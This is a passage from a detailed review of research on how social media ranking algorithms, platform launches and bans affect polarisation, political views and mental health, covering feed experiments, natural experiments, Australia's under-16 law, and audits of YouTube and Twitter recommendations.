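Switching the algorithm on moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. For example, people were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift. Switching the algorithm off changed the index by 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. The switch-off experiment had three times as many people, and its margin of error is small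 enough to rule out a shift back of the same size.

Affective polarisation did not change. People can change their minds about a war or a court case without feeling differently about the other party. A study that measured only this kind of polarisation would have found no political effect from the algorithm.

#### The followed-accounts explanation

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changes whom people follow, and that people keep following those accounts after it is switched off. In the recorded feeds, the algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer from news organisations (11 per cent of posts, compared with 27 per cent). Some users then follow accounts they have discovered this way, so those accounts appear in their chronological feeds too.

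The researchers checked this by comparing the chronological feeds that people in each group saw, or would have seen, at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds. Among people who had started with the algorithm, switching it off made no significant difference to the accounts they followed or to the conservative share of their chronological feeds. This would be hysteresis, in which an effect persists after its cause is removed, and it could help explain why a chronological feed did not change attitudes in the experiments with Meta.

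The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the main result. Fewer than half of the participants let the researchers see whom they followed. Among those who had started with the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of the people assigned to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who were not. Each group had fewer than 300 people, so the difference is roughly ten people.

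#### The rival explanation

The two experiments also involved different kinds of people. Users had to choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. They might react more strongly to any change in their feeds, which would make the results differ between the groups even if the algorithm had no lasting effect.

Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other in age, education and similar traits, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that this cannot rule out unmeasured differences, such as a desire for control. A direct test would take chronological users, switch the algorithm on for a random half, and later switch it off again for some of them. Nobody in the experiment went through both changes, so the design does not support the Nature Asia press release's description of the shift as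 persisting after users returned to a chronological feed.

### What users believe about one another

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, has an open architecture that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 active Bluesky users, all Democrats or Republicans, for an eight-week experiment around the 2024 election (Northwestern University, 2026). According to a summary of their paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, they randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and one was chronological. The third, which they call "diversified extremity", showed fewer posts from extreme and very frequent posters, fewer toxic posts and more constructive ones.

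The researchers theorise that a feed can distort what people believe about others without changing their own opinions. Someone who sees insults all day may conclude that most users approve of them. The engagement-based feed contained 5 per cent more moral, emotional and group-against-group posts than the chronological feed before the election and 23 per cent more afterwards. It also made people about 5 points less accurate in judging which kinds of political posts other users find acceptable. After the election, it raised perceived dislike by about 4.5 points for the other party and 3.5 for the user's own.

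The diversified feed improved accuracy but did not significantly change animosity. It also preserved people's enjoyment of Bluesky after the election, when enjoyment fell among users of the engagement-based feed. Neither feed detectably changed how users behaved towards hostile posts. Few people engaged with toxic content, and the most active 5 per cent accounted for three-quarters of that engagement.

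Contrary to the usual worry, users underestimated how much toxic political content their peers would tolerate. A referee who reviewed the plan before the experiment had pointed out that if a hostile feed makes people think hostility is more acceptable, it could be bringing them closer to the truth (*Peer Review File*, 2026). Researchers can tell whether it does only if they also measure what users actually accept.

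Other referees doubted that the experiment was large enough to detect changes in animosity, and the final design did little to address this. The researchers planned to detect effects of 0.20 SD, about seven times the pooled effect on polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Their null results on animosity therefore do not rule out effects of the size that other feed experiments have found. They did improve the design by recruiting people who already used the network. They had originally planned to pay 1,600 people to open new, anonymous accounts, but a referee objected that these people would have no friends or reputation there.

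Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) likens the experiment's engagement-based feed to those most platforms use. How closely it resembles them is uncertain, because the researchers built it themselves and could not copy a large platform's private models and data. The experiment therefore provides more direct evidence about the three feeds it tested on Bluesky than about the feeds on Facebook or TikTok.

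### Mood, loneliness and the removal of toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a working paper from the University of Warwick, found that removing toxic content from people's feeds worsened their mood. Their browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if the Perspective classifier predicted that at least a third of human raters would call them toxic. Over six weeks, this cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.8 per cent to almost nothing.

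Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD relative to the control group. On standard clinical questionnaires, this was 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 1.0 out of 27 for depression. The share of people above the usual screening cut-off for moderate symptoms on either questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points. In a control group, the extension hid posts at random, at a similar rate. That group's symptoms did not rise, so gaps in the feed cannot explain the result.

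Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think this rise explains the change. An angry post from a friend is unpleasant, but it also tells the reader what the friend cares about. Several comparisons fit this account. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where strangers discuss particular topics. Most of the toxic political posts whose side the researchers could identify favoured the participant's own party. On Facebook, for example, 48 per cent of toxic political posts favoured the participant's side, 11 per cent favoured the other, and the rest were ambiguous. However, none of these comparisons is randomised, and the loneliness estimate uses only the second of two waves of participants. When the researchers added later answers from the first wave, the estimate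 fell to 0.21 SD.

The main result needs replication. The analysis includes 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although dropout was similar in the treated and control groups. An experiment this precise has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.14 SD. If the true effect is much smaller, its result would be statistically significant only when chance had exaggerated the effect.

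Other experiments did not find the same harm. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranking that demoted toxic posts left well-being almost unchanged, with an interval from about −0.05 to +0.06 SD. Piccardi and colleagues asked people about their emotions while they scrolled. Those shown fewer hostile posts were 5 points less angry and almost 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale, but the survey afterwards showed no difference. These findings could all be correct. Demoting a friend's hostile post leaves it further down the feed, whereas hiding it removes it, and people may feel calmer while scrolling yet more isolated after six weeks. The studies also used different questionnaires. Until someone compares demoting with hiding in one experiment, platforms have reason to be cautious about hiding whatever a toxicity filter catches.

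In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the Add News intervention lowered polarisation the most but also worsened users' reported experiences the most. The experience index was based on whether users said they had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. Add News filled part of the feed with posts from accounts that users had not chosen to follow, and these posts often contained bad news.

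### The five experiments compared

| Experiment | Platform | Length | Change made | Outcomes that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 10 days, 7 with changed feeds | Demoted hostile political posts or added more | Warmth towards the other party, +2.1 or −2.5 degrees; anger and sadness while scrolling |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X, Reddit | 6 months | Five new rankings | Polarisation −0.027 SD; trust +1.7 points; user experience −0.038 SD; time on site |
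| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 7 weeks | Switched X's algorithm on or off | On: views 0.12 SD more conservative, more engagement, different accounts followed. Off: no change in attitudes |
| Brady and colleagues | Bluesky | 8 weeks | Engagement-based, chronological or diversified feed | Accuracy about what others accept; perceived dislike; enjoyment |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Facebook, X, Reddit | 6 weeks | Hid toxic posts and comments | Anxiety and depression +0.15 SD; loneliness +0.34 SD |

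Affective polarisation changed in the two experiments that altered which kinds of political content people saw. Researchers detected no change when they replaced an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, on X or in the experiments with Meta. One plausible reason is that a chronological feed still contains every insult from the accounts a user follows. This contrast is not clear-cut, though, because the confidence interval for switching X's algorithm on runs from about −0.04 to +0.03 SD, which includes effects as small as the one Stray and colleagues found.

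The experiments also answer different questions. Gauthier and colleagues estimated how X's existing algorithm affects its users. Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues tested whether a different feed could make people less hostile. A positive result does not show that the existing feed made them hostile, because a different feed could reduce hostility that has other causes.

All five experiments changed feeds for scattered individuals, so they don't measure network effects. Stray and colleagues expect polarisation to fall more if a platform adopted their rankings, but creators could learn to imitate whatever the classifier scores as compassionate or well reasoned.

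Some of these experiments were independent of the platforms but still had support from the technology industry. Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, helped to pay for both the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and the toxicity study, and its staff helped to build the two Uprank rankings. The results do not look like promotion for Jigsaw, since filtering with Perspective appeared to make people more anxious and depressed.

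The supply of participants is the harder limit on outside research. Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people to recruit 9,386, and spent over $400,000 doing so. They used so many market research companies at once that they believe they exhausted the supply of participants for several weeks.

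## Evidence from whole populations: surveys, staggered launches and bans

When Facebook opened at a college in 2004, most of the students joined within days. A national ban also applies to millions of people at once. The effects of changes on this scale include users' influence on one another, which experiments on scattered individuals leave out. But the colleges and countries were not chosen at random, so researchers need another way to estimate what would have happened without the change.

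### Correlations between digital media and democracy

Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, Lisa Oswald and colleagues reviewed 496 articles on digital media and politics in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (2023). The articles date from 2001 to 2021 and cover ten political variables, according to Hertie School's *Are digital media bad for democracy*. People who used digital media more tended to participate more in politics and consume more information, particularly in autocracies and emerging democracies. Greater use was also associated with lower political trust, more populism and more polarisation, and these links were stronger in established democracies.

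In 2025, researchers at Tongji University, Cambridge and Duke repeated the review with studies up to March 2024 and confirmed the pattern. In its press release about their work, *The evidence is piling up*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development announces that digital media threatens democracy. Oswald is more careful in the same release, where she calls the mounting evidence "correlative" and says the urgent question is "What causes what?"

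More studies of the same kind will not answer her question, because they would show the same link if distrustful people simply spent more time online. The category "digital media" is also broad, since it includes news websites and messaging as well as ranked feeds.

Comparing trends between countries avoids some of these problems, because the internet spread through all rich countries at roughly the same time. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2022), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, traced how people in twelve countries had rated their own and other parties over four decades. Affective polarisation rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries, and fell in the remaining six. Social media alone therefore can't be enough to polarise a country. It could still have contributed in the United States if its effect depends on something else, such as a two-party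 system or partisan television. Twelve countries are too few to test many such combinations.

### The dispute over adolescents

Researchers have argued longest over whether social media harms teenagers, often using the same surveys. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed answers from more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain. There are many defensible ways to define technology use and well-being and to choose control variables, so they ran the analysis with thousands of combinations. Technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, which they considered too little to justify a change in policy.

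Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues reanalysed the surveys in 2022 and drew the opposite conclusion. They separated social media from television and other screen use, and girls from boys, and found considerably stronger links for girls' social media use. They also objected to some of the control variables. If social media damages a girl's relationship with her parents, and that makes her unhappy, then controlling for the relationship removes part of the harm from the estimate.

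The two sides also disagree about what counts as small. If technology use explains 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, the correlation between them is about −0.06. A teenager whose use is one standard deviation above the mean would then, on average, have well-being about 0.06 standard deviations below the mean. If the link is causal, that difference could matter across millions of teenagers.

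The harder disagreement is over whether the link between social media use and poor mental health is causal. Twenge and Haidt argue that it is, pointing out that adolescent depression rose as smartphones and social media spread. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* for *Nature* in 2024, replied that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more. Bethany Teachman similarly said, in comments published by the University of Virginia, that in some cases the problems seem to come before the heavier use. The timing also doesn't establish causation because many other things changed in the same years.

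The US National Academies concluded in 2024 that social media can harm individual teenagers, but found insufficient evidence that it was causing ill health across the adolescent population, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Australia’s Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution*. Surveys published in 2026 have not supplied that evidence. Researchers at UNSW Sydney found more anxiety and depression among adolescents who had started using social media younger, according to Therapy Toronto's *Starting social media younger linked to anxiety, depression in teens*. A study from Adelaide University, described in AdNews' *No access to social media might be as harmful as excessive use* (2026), linked moderate use to better well-being than either heavy use or none. Neither finding shows what would happen if a given child started later or used social media less, because the groups may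 differ in other ways. For example, teenagers with no social media may have strict parents or few friends to talk to on it.

I think Orben, Przybylski and Odgers are right that the correlations prove little, but I don't think this shows that the effect is negligible. To learn more, researchers need a change in access that did not depend on how users felt.

### Difference-in-differences

A staggered launch can provide a comparison group. Suppose Facebook opens at college A in 2004 and at college B a year later. The table gives invented figures for the share of students who report depression.

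| | Before A gets Facebook | After A gets Facebook | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College A | 28% | 32% | +4 points |
| College B (still without Facebook) | 24% | 26% | +2 points |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at college B from the change at college A. Depression rose by 4 points at A and 2 points at B, so the estimated effect is 2 points. The 6-point gap between the colleges afterwards would overstate the effect because A had more depression to begin with, and so would A's 4-point rise, because depression was rising at B too.

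This removes any fixed difference between the colleges and any change common to both. It assumes parallel trends, which here means that depression at A would also have risen by 2 points without Facebook. If A had raised its fees in the same year and the extra debt had made students anxious, researchers would wrongly attribute that effect to Facebook. They cannot test the assumption directly, but they can check whether depression at the two colleges was moving in parallel before the launch.

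### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin applied this method to Facebook's first two years. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and expanded to other colleges in stages. Users needed a college email address to join until it opened to the public in September 2006. The researchers found the launch dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, and combined them with a national student health survey that had asked the same questions since 2000.

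Braghieri and colleagues' main analysis uses 359,827 responses. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 SD, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. They estimate that, on a standard clinical questionnaire, this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25 to 27 per cent. The effect was stronger among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank. The researchers therefore think that Facebook harmed students mainly by encouraging social comparison.

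The survey did not record who had a Facebook account, so the estimate covers everyone at the college, including students who never joined. This is close to the society-level effect that a deactivation trial does not measure, though only for one campus. About 85 per cent of students joined, and most of the harm probably fell on them, because harm confined to the students who did not join would have had to average an implausibly large 0.57 SD per student.

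Facebook launched first at selective colleges, whose students already had worse mental health. The method cancels out fixed differences between colleges, but different trends in mental health could still bias the estimate. The researchers found no sign of diverging trends before the launches, and the estimate fell only slightly, to 0.077 SD, when they allowed each group of colleges its own steady trend. They also compared students at the same college in the same term who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, which does not require colleges to follow parallel trends.

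The usual regression also uses colleges that already have Facebook as controls for those that have just got it. If harm accumulates, students at the early colleges are still getting worse, and subtracting their decline hides some of the harm at the later ones. Methods that avoid these comparisons showed an effect that grew over the terms after launch, so studies of a few weeks' exposure or abstention may miss part of the effect.

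Even so, the data cover only four groups of launches, one for each term from spring 2004 to autumn 2005. An unrelated change that affected one group of colleges around the time of its launch could distort the result, though dropping each group in turn changed it little. Where the survey's response rate is known, it averaged 37 per cent.

The researchers also estimate that Facebook could account for about 24 per cent of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. They divided their estimated effect, 2.96 percentage points, by a total rise of 12.15 points. This calculation assumes that Facebook had the same effect in 2019 as in 2005 and that its effects do not accumulate, which their own results call into question. They describe the assumptions as strong, and I would put little weight on the figure.

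### Instrumental variables

People and places often adopt a technology gradually and for their own reasons, so researchers have no clean launch date to use. They look instead for an instrument, which is something that affects how much people use the technology but has no other connection with the outcome.

Müller and Schwarz used the South by Southwest festival in Texas as their instrument in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023). Twitter became popular there in March 2007, and the people who joined around then spread it in their home counties. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 per cent of people use Twitter in counties with many of these early users and 10 per cent in otherwise similar counties. Suppose also that hate crimes later rise by 5 per million people in the first group and by 4 in the second. The estimated effect of each extra percentage point of Twitter use is then (5 − 4) / (12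 − 10), or 0.5 hate crimes per million people.

The calculation is valid only if early festival-goers affected hate crime solely by increasing Twitter use. No test can fully confirm this exclusion assumption. Counties that send people to a technology festival are likely to be younger and better educated, and may have reacted differently to Donald Trump for those reasons. Müller and Schwarz tried to address this by controlling for followers of the festival who had joined Twitter in earlier months, who should be similar but joined before the festival made Twitter popular.

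"From Hashtag to Hate Crime" found that counties with Twitter use one standard deviation higher had a 38 per cent larger increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes after Trump began his presidential campaign. Besides the exclusion assumption, the main worry is that recorded hate crimes may not match actual ones, because American police forces differ in how fully they record them and Twitter may have made victims or journalists more likely to report them.

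In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya combined maps of 3G coverage with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They mainly used difference-in-differences to compare regions that gained coverage at different times. As a further check, they used lightning as an instrument, because frequent strikes damage equipment and slow the spread of mobile networks. Approval of government fell as coverage grew, but only in countries that did not censor the internet. In Europe, populist opposition parties gained votes.

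Lightning may fail the exclusion assumption, since it also damages power lines, and people may blame the government for blackouts. A larger problem is that mobile internet brings news sites, search and private messages along with social media. The researchers also found that 3G helped expose real corruption. Some of the lost trust may therefore have been undeserved, in which case a falling score on a trust survey would reflect better-informed citizens.

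An instrument also identifies the effect only in places where it changes adoption. Lightning affects 3G coverage in regions where somewhat higher repair costs decide whether an operator builds a mast. A capital city would have got 3G regardless of lightning, so the lightning estimate doesn't measure the effect in capitals. Likewise, the festival estimate doesn't measure the effect in counties that would have taken up Twitter anyway.

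According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, natural experiments of this kind fairly consistently show that social media increases hate crime and polarisation and lowers trust, while randomised trials give small or conflicting results. They attribute the gap to effects that pass between people or take years to build up. They may be right, but the gap could also arise from a bias shared by the natural experiments, for example if places that adopt technology early differ in ways the controls miss, or if journals prefer striking results. The study of Facebook at colleges gives some reason to think that spillovers are not always large. Its estimate for severe depression, 0.07 SD, is close to the 0.09 SD by which four weeks without Facebook reduced feelings of depression in the 2018 deactivation trial, although the two studies are 14 years apart and concern different people.

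### Australia's minimum age

On 10 December 2025, Australia became the first country to bar under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The law covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Platforms that fail to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s off can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. If all under-16s left together, researchers could observe something close to the collective exit that students in the TikTok and Instagram study said they would pay for.

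So far most have stayed. The latest official evaluation is eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), published by the Australian online safety regulator in July. It compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect with their answers three to four months later:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
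| Says most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent unaware of the child's recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities. eSafety, the regulator, concludes that it is too early to judge the policy because the conditions it needs to work do not yet exist. eSafety also enforces the law it is evaluating, though Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study and reviewed the findings.

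This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so other changes between the two surveys could bias the result. The children were about four months older at the second survey, and older teenagers use social media more, so the comparison probably understates the fall in use. The first survey took place near the end of the Australian school year and the second during term, which could have raised or lowered their use.

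Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be much alike, except that the law applies only to the younger one. If the law works, social media use should jump at the sixteenth birthday. In a survey of 408 adolescents three months after the law took effect, they found no clear evidence of a jump.

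That null result is weak evidence that the law did nothing. The researchers designed the study to detect a 45-percentage-point gap in daily use, a very large effect. Their before-and-after figures suggest a reduction. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16, so a simple difference-in-differences estimate is −18 percentage points. I would not rely on that estimate either, because the groups are small and there is no particular reason to expect 14-year-olds and 16-year-olds to follow parallel trends.

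Comparing children just under and just over 16 also misses the effect on whole peer groups, which is what makes a national ban worth studying. The two age groups share classrooms and many of the same friends, so both are affected if fewer classmates post on Instagram. The comparison cancels out this shared effect, just as a trial on individuals would.

A third study, *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), found in March and April that 63.8 per cent of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a banned platform in the past week, against 87.1 per cent of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would have matched the older one without the ban, about 27 per cent were complying. The estimate rises to 35 per cent when the comparison is with American 14- and 15-year-olds, of whom 97.5 per cent used the platforms, and falls to about 21 per cent when it is with Australian 16-year-olds alone,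 of whom 81 per cent did. None of these comparisons uses data from before the ban, and the smaller fall that eSafety measured among the same children suggests that some of the gap is due to age.

Compliance also seems to be unstable. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 239 teenagers what share of their peers would have to stop before they would stop too. Those under the ban answered 69 per cent on average, but believed that only 30 per cent had stopped. They also thought that teenagers who complied were less popular. From these answers the researchers calculated that compliance would be stable only at about 18 per cent. A revised version of the paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), reports that compliance fell from about 25 per cent to about 5 per cent within two months. People are poor at predicting their own behaviour in hypothetical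 cases, but the forecast was right about the direction. Two of the researchers have a financial interest in a company that makes tools for limiting screen time. The company had no role in the study.

### What evasion does to the estimate

Children evade the law easily, and often they don't need to. Among those who kept an account, half told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37 per cent had listed their age as 16 or over. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, but this official count may overstate the law's effect because a child may have several accounts and can open another.

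Because so many children evade the law, a study of well-being measures the effect of passing it, which may be far smaller than the effect of leaving social media. The share of children using restricted platforms fell by 4.4 percentage points. If stopping improves a child's well-being by 0.1 SD and the law does nothing for children who carry on, average well-being would rise by 0.044 × 0.1, or 0.0044 SD. A study comparing two separate groups would need about 810,000 children in each to detect a difference that small. If every user had stopped, the average would have risen by 0.086 SD, and about 2,100 children in each group would be enough. So if a study found no change in well-being in Australia, that would not be evidence that social media is harmless.

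A real ban also affects children who keep their accounts. Some of their friends may have left, and they may now be hiding what they do from their parents, as the fall in parental awareness suggests. These effects violate the exclusion assumption needed to treat the ban as an instrument and divide the change in well-being by the fall in use. The division gives the right answer, 0.1 SD, in the invented example, but with a real ban it would wrongly attribute these effects to the children who stopped.

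Substitution also changes what the estimate measures, as it did in the deactivation trials. After the ban, children in the official survey used messaging services and online games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 per cent.

### Other changes at the same time

A ban's effects are hard to isolate because governments seldom change just one thing at a time. Australia launched a national publicity campaign in October 2025, before the first survey began, and eSafety moved towards stricter enforcement on 31 March 2026, during the second. In June the government said it would double the maximum penalty, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in July 2026. An evaluation at twelve months will therefore measure a different policy from the one that took effect in December 2025. If children's well-being has improved by then, researchers will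 have to separate the effect of lower social media use from the effects of the campaign, new rules for other online services and anything else that affects Australian teenagers.

The same difficulty arose in a more extreme form when Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, ordered internet providers to block VKontakte, a Russian social network, in May 2017, during the conflict with Russia. Golovchenko (2022), in *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, used the sudden ban as a natural experiment and found that activity on the network fell even among pro-Russian users, who had the strongest reasons to get round the ban. Blocks that users can evade may therefore still reduce use, perhaps because many people won't put up with a small inconvenience. Unlike Australia's law, Ukraine's block made the site harder for everybody to reach.

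The fall in activity can credibly be attributed to the block because it was abrupt and the block directly restricted access to VKontakte. An effect on political attitudes would be much harder to establish. The same decree blocked other Russian services, including the search engine Yandex, the fighting and the news coverage of it continued, and users could move to Facebook. Even with perfect surveys of Ukrainian opinion before and after the block, researchers could not tell how much of any change came from losing VKontakte.

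Later results from Australia's evaluation may be more informative than the first. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes a study that will follow children who were 10 to 16 at the start for more than two years, some of them into adulthood. It began with 4,121 children and will add smartphone tracking and administrative records to the surveys, so it should rely less on children's own reports of their use. A longer study can detect slow effects, but it also allows more time for other causes to affect the outcomes.

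### Separating the recommender from the platform

Like a deactivation trial, a launch or a ban changes the whole platform, so researchers can seldom tell how much of the effect comes from the ranking. In the best of these studies, which compares colleges with and without Facebook, probably none of it does. Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006, about a year after the last group of colleges in the study had gained access. Before then, students used the site to look up one another's profiles. The study is therefore evidence that a social network can harm mental health without a recommender system.

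The study of Twitter and hate crime has a similar problem, since Twitter did not start ranking its main timeline until 2016, after Trump's campaign had begun. The 3G study is even less direct evidence about recommender systems, because it estimates the effect of the mobile internet. Australia's law removes children's accounts but leaves some content open to anyone, so a child who is signed out of YouTube can still get recommendations, though they are based on less personal history.

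If the harm comes from comparing oneself with classmates, a government could not prevent it by requiring chronological feeds. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* suggests that algorithms mostly reinforce social forces that already exist. On that view, the effects of the ranking and the network may not be separate quantities, since the same ranking might do much more damage in a hostile society than in a calm one.

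The ideal natural experiment would be a new ranking that reached some countries or regions a year or more before others, while the rest of the platform stayed the same. Platforms rarely provide one. They tend to test a change on randomly chosen users for a few weeks and then launch it for everybody, as Facebook did with News Feed. After the launch, no users without the change remain to serve as a comparison group.

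## Audits of what feeds show, and simulations of whole networks

In an audit, researchers record what a ranking shows a user and compare it with what another ranking would have shown her. They can do this even after the ranking has reached everyone. Audits measure exposure directly, but not its effects on people. To study what would happen if an entire network changed its ranking, researchers simulate a network and change the ranking there.

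Auditors mainly collect feeds by running automated accounts that watch or scroll by fixed rules, or by asking real users to install software that copies their feeds. Automated accounts are cheap to run and easy to control, but the preferences they simulate may not match those of any real user. Donated feeds come from real users, but only those willing to install the software.

### Bots that copy real viewers

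Critics have accused YouTube of leading viewers step by step towards extreme videos. Some early audits with bots found partisan recommendations, while studies of real viewers found that their viewing did not become more radical the longer they stayed. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* by giving bots the viewing histories of real Americans.

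Researchers ran four logged-in bots for each of 125 viewers. All four first watched the same 60 videos from the viewer's history, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the viewer had watched, while the other three followed recommendations. Of those three, one always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the first 30 sidebar videos, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.

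The four paths hardly differed for centrist viewers. For heavy viewers of far-right videos, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with more moderate videos than the viewer had chosen. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewers' preferences have mattered more than recommendations, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. The results are good evidence that YouTube does not lead passive viewers to extreme videos, but weaker evidence about what people would watch without a recommender, because the real viewers saw recommendations too. If one of 30 suggested videos is extreme, a far-right viewer may click on it every time, while a bot that picks at random will play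 it about one time in 30. The method counts that whole difference as the viewer's preference, although she might never have found the video without the suggestion.

### Changing the recommendations on a copy of YouTube

An audit cannot show whether more partisan recommendations would change anyone's mind. To test this, Liu, Baum and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube and used its real videos and recommendations (*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, 2023). Across three experiments, 7,851 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video they chose the next from four suggestions, watching up to five videos in all. One randomly assigned group got suggestions that mostly took the same side as the video just watched, and another got an evenly balanced set.

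The slanted suggestions changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but did not detectably polarise their attitudes. The slant was stronger than YouTube's own, so the result is evidence against large, immediate effects of partisan recommendations. But a single session of five videos is very little exposure compared with years of viewing, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out long-term effects or effects on a few susceptible people.

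### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter with donated feeds. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten in the user's engagement-based feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated the tweets from both sets in random order, without being told which feed each tweet came from.

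Compared with the chronological tweets, the engagement-based ones were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (both by 0.24 SD) and angrier (by 0.47 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD). These differences are in standard deviations of tweet ratings, so they are not comparable with the feed experiments' effects on people's general polarisation. An insulting tweet can make a reader feel worse about Republicans just after reading it without changing the reader's opinion of them a week later.

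Users said they wanted to see the engagement-based tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones overall (by 0.06 SD), but they wanted the engagement-based political tweets less than the chronological political ones (by 0.18 SD). Milli and colleagues therefore built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that user most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-based feed, but almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell much further, and readers did not see more tweets from their own side.

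### What "amplification" is relative to

Saying that an algorithm "amplifies" hostile posts, as headlines about such audits tend to, is meaningless unless the baseline is named. Suppose 12 per cent of the posts in a user's engagement-based feed are hostile (this and the other percentages in the table are invented).

| Baseline | Hostile posts in baseline | Hostile posts in her feed, relative to baseline |
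|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from accounts she follows | 8% | 1.5 times as common |
| Newest posts from everyone on the platform | 16% | 0.75 times as common |
| Posts she says she wants to see | 6% | Twice as common |

All three comparisons could be correct. The first measures what the ranking adds to her choice of accounts, the second the combined effect of the ranking and her choices, and the third how far the feed departs from her wishes. A platform criticized using the first comparison could truthfully cite the second in its defense.

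The answer also depends on the kind of content. In 2020, Facebook's ranking showed users more uncivil posts but fewer posts from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed did.

Milli and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness of a chronological baseline. Over time, the algorithm also influences whom people follow and what they write. This makes the chronological and algorithmic feeds more alike, so an audit could find less amplification the longer an algorithm has been in use.

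Outside auditors also cannot see the posts that a platform considered and left out, but researchers running a simulation can. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, compared seven feeds on a simulated network of 1,000 users. They used two chronological feeds as baselines, one that drew on everyone's posts and one that favoured followed accounts, and compared each ranking with the baseline that treated followed accounts the same way. A single baseline would have mixed up the effect of ranking by popularity with the effect of favouring followed accounts.

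### One model, step by step

An agent-based model is a program in which simulated users follow set rules. Researchers can run it once with everybody on feed A and again with everybody on feed B to calculate the society-level effect that no trial on scattered individuals can measure. The accuracy of the result depends on how closely the rules match real users' behavior.

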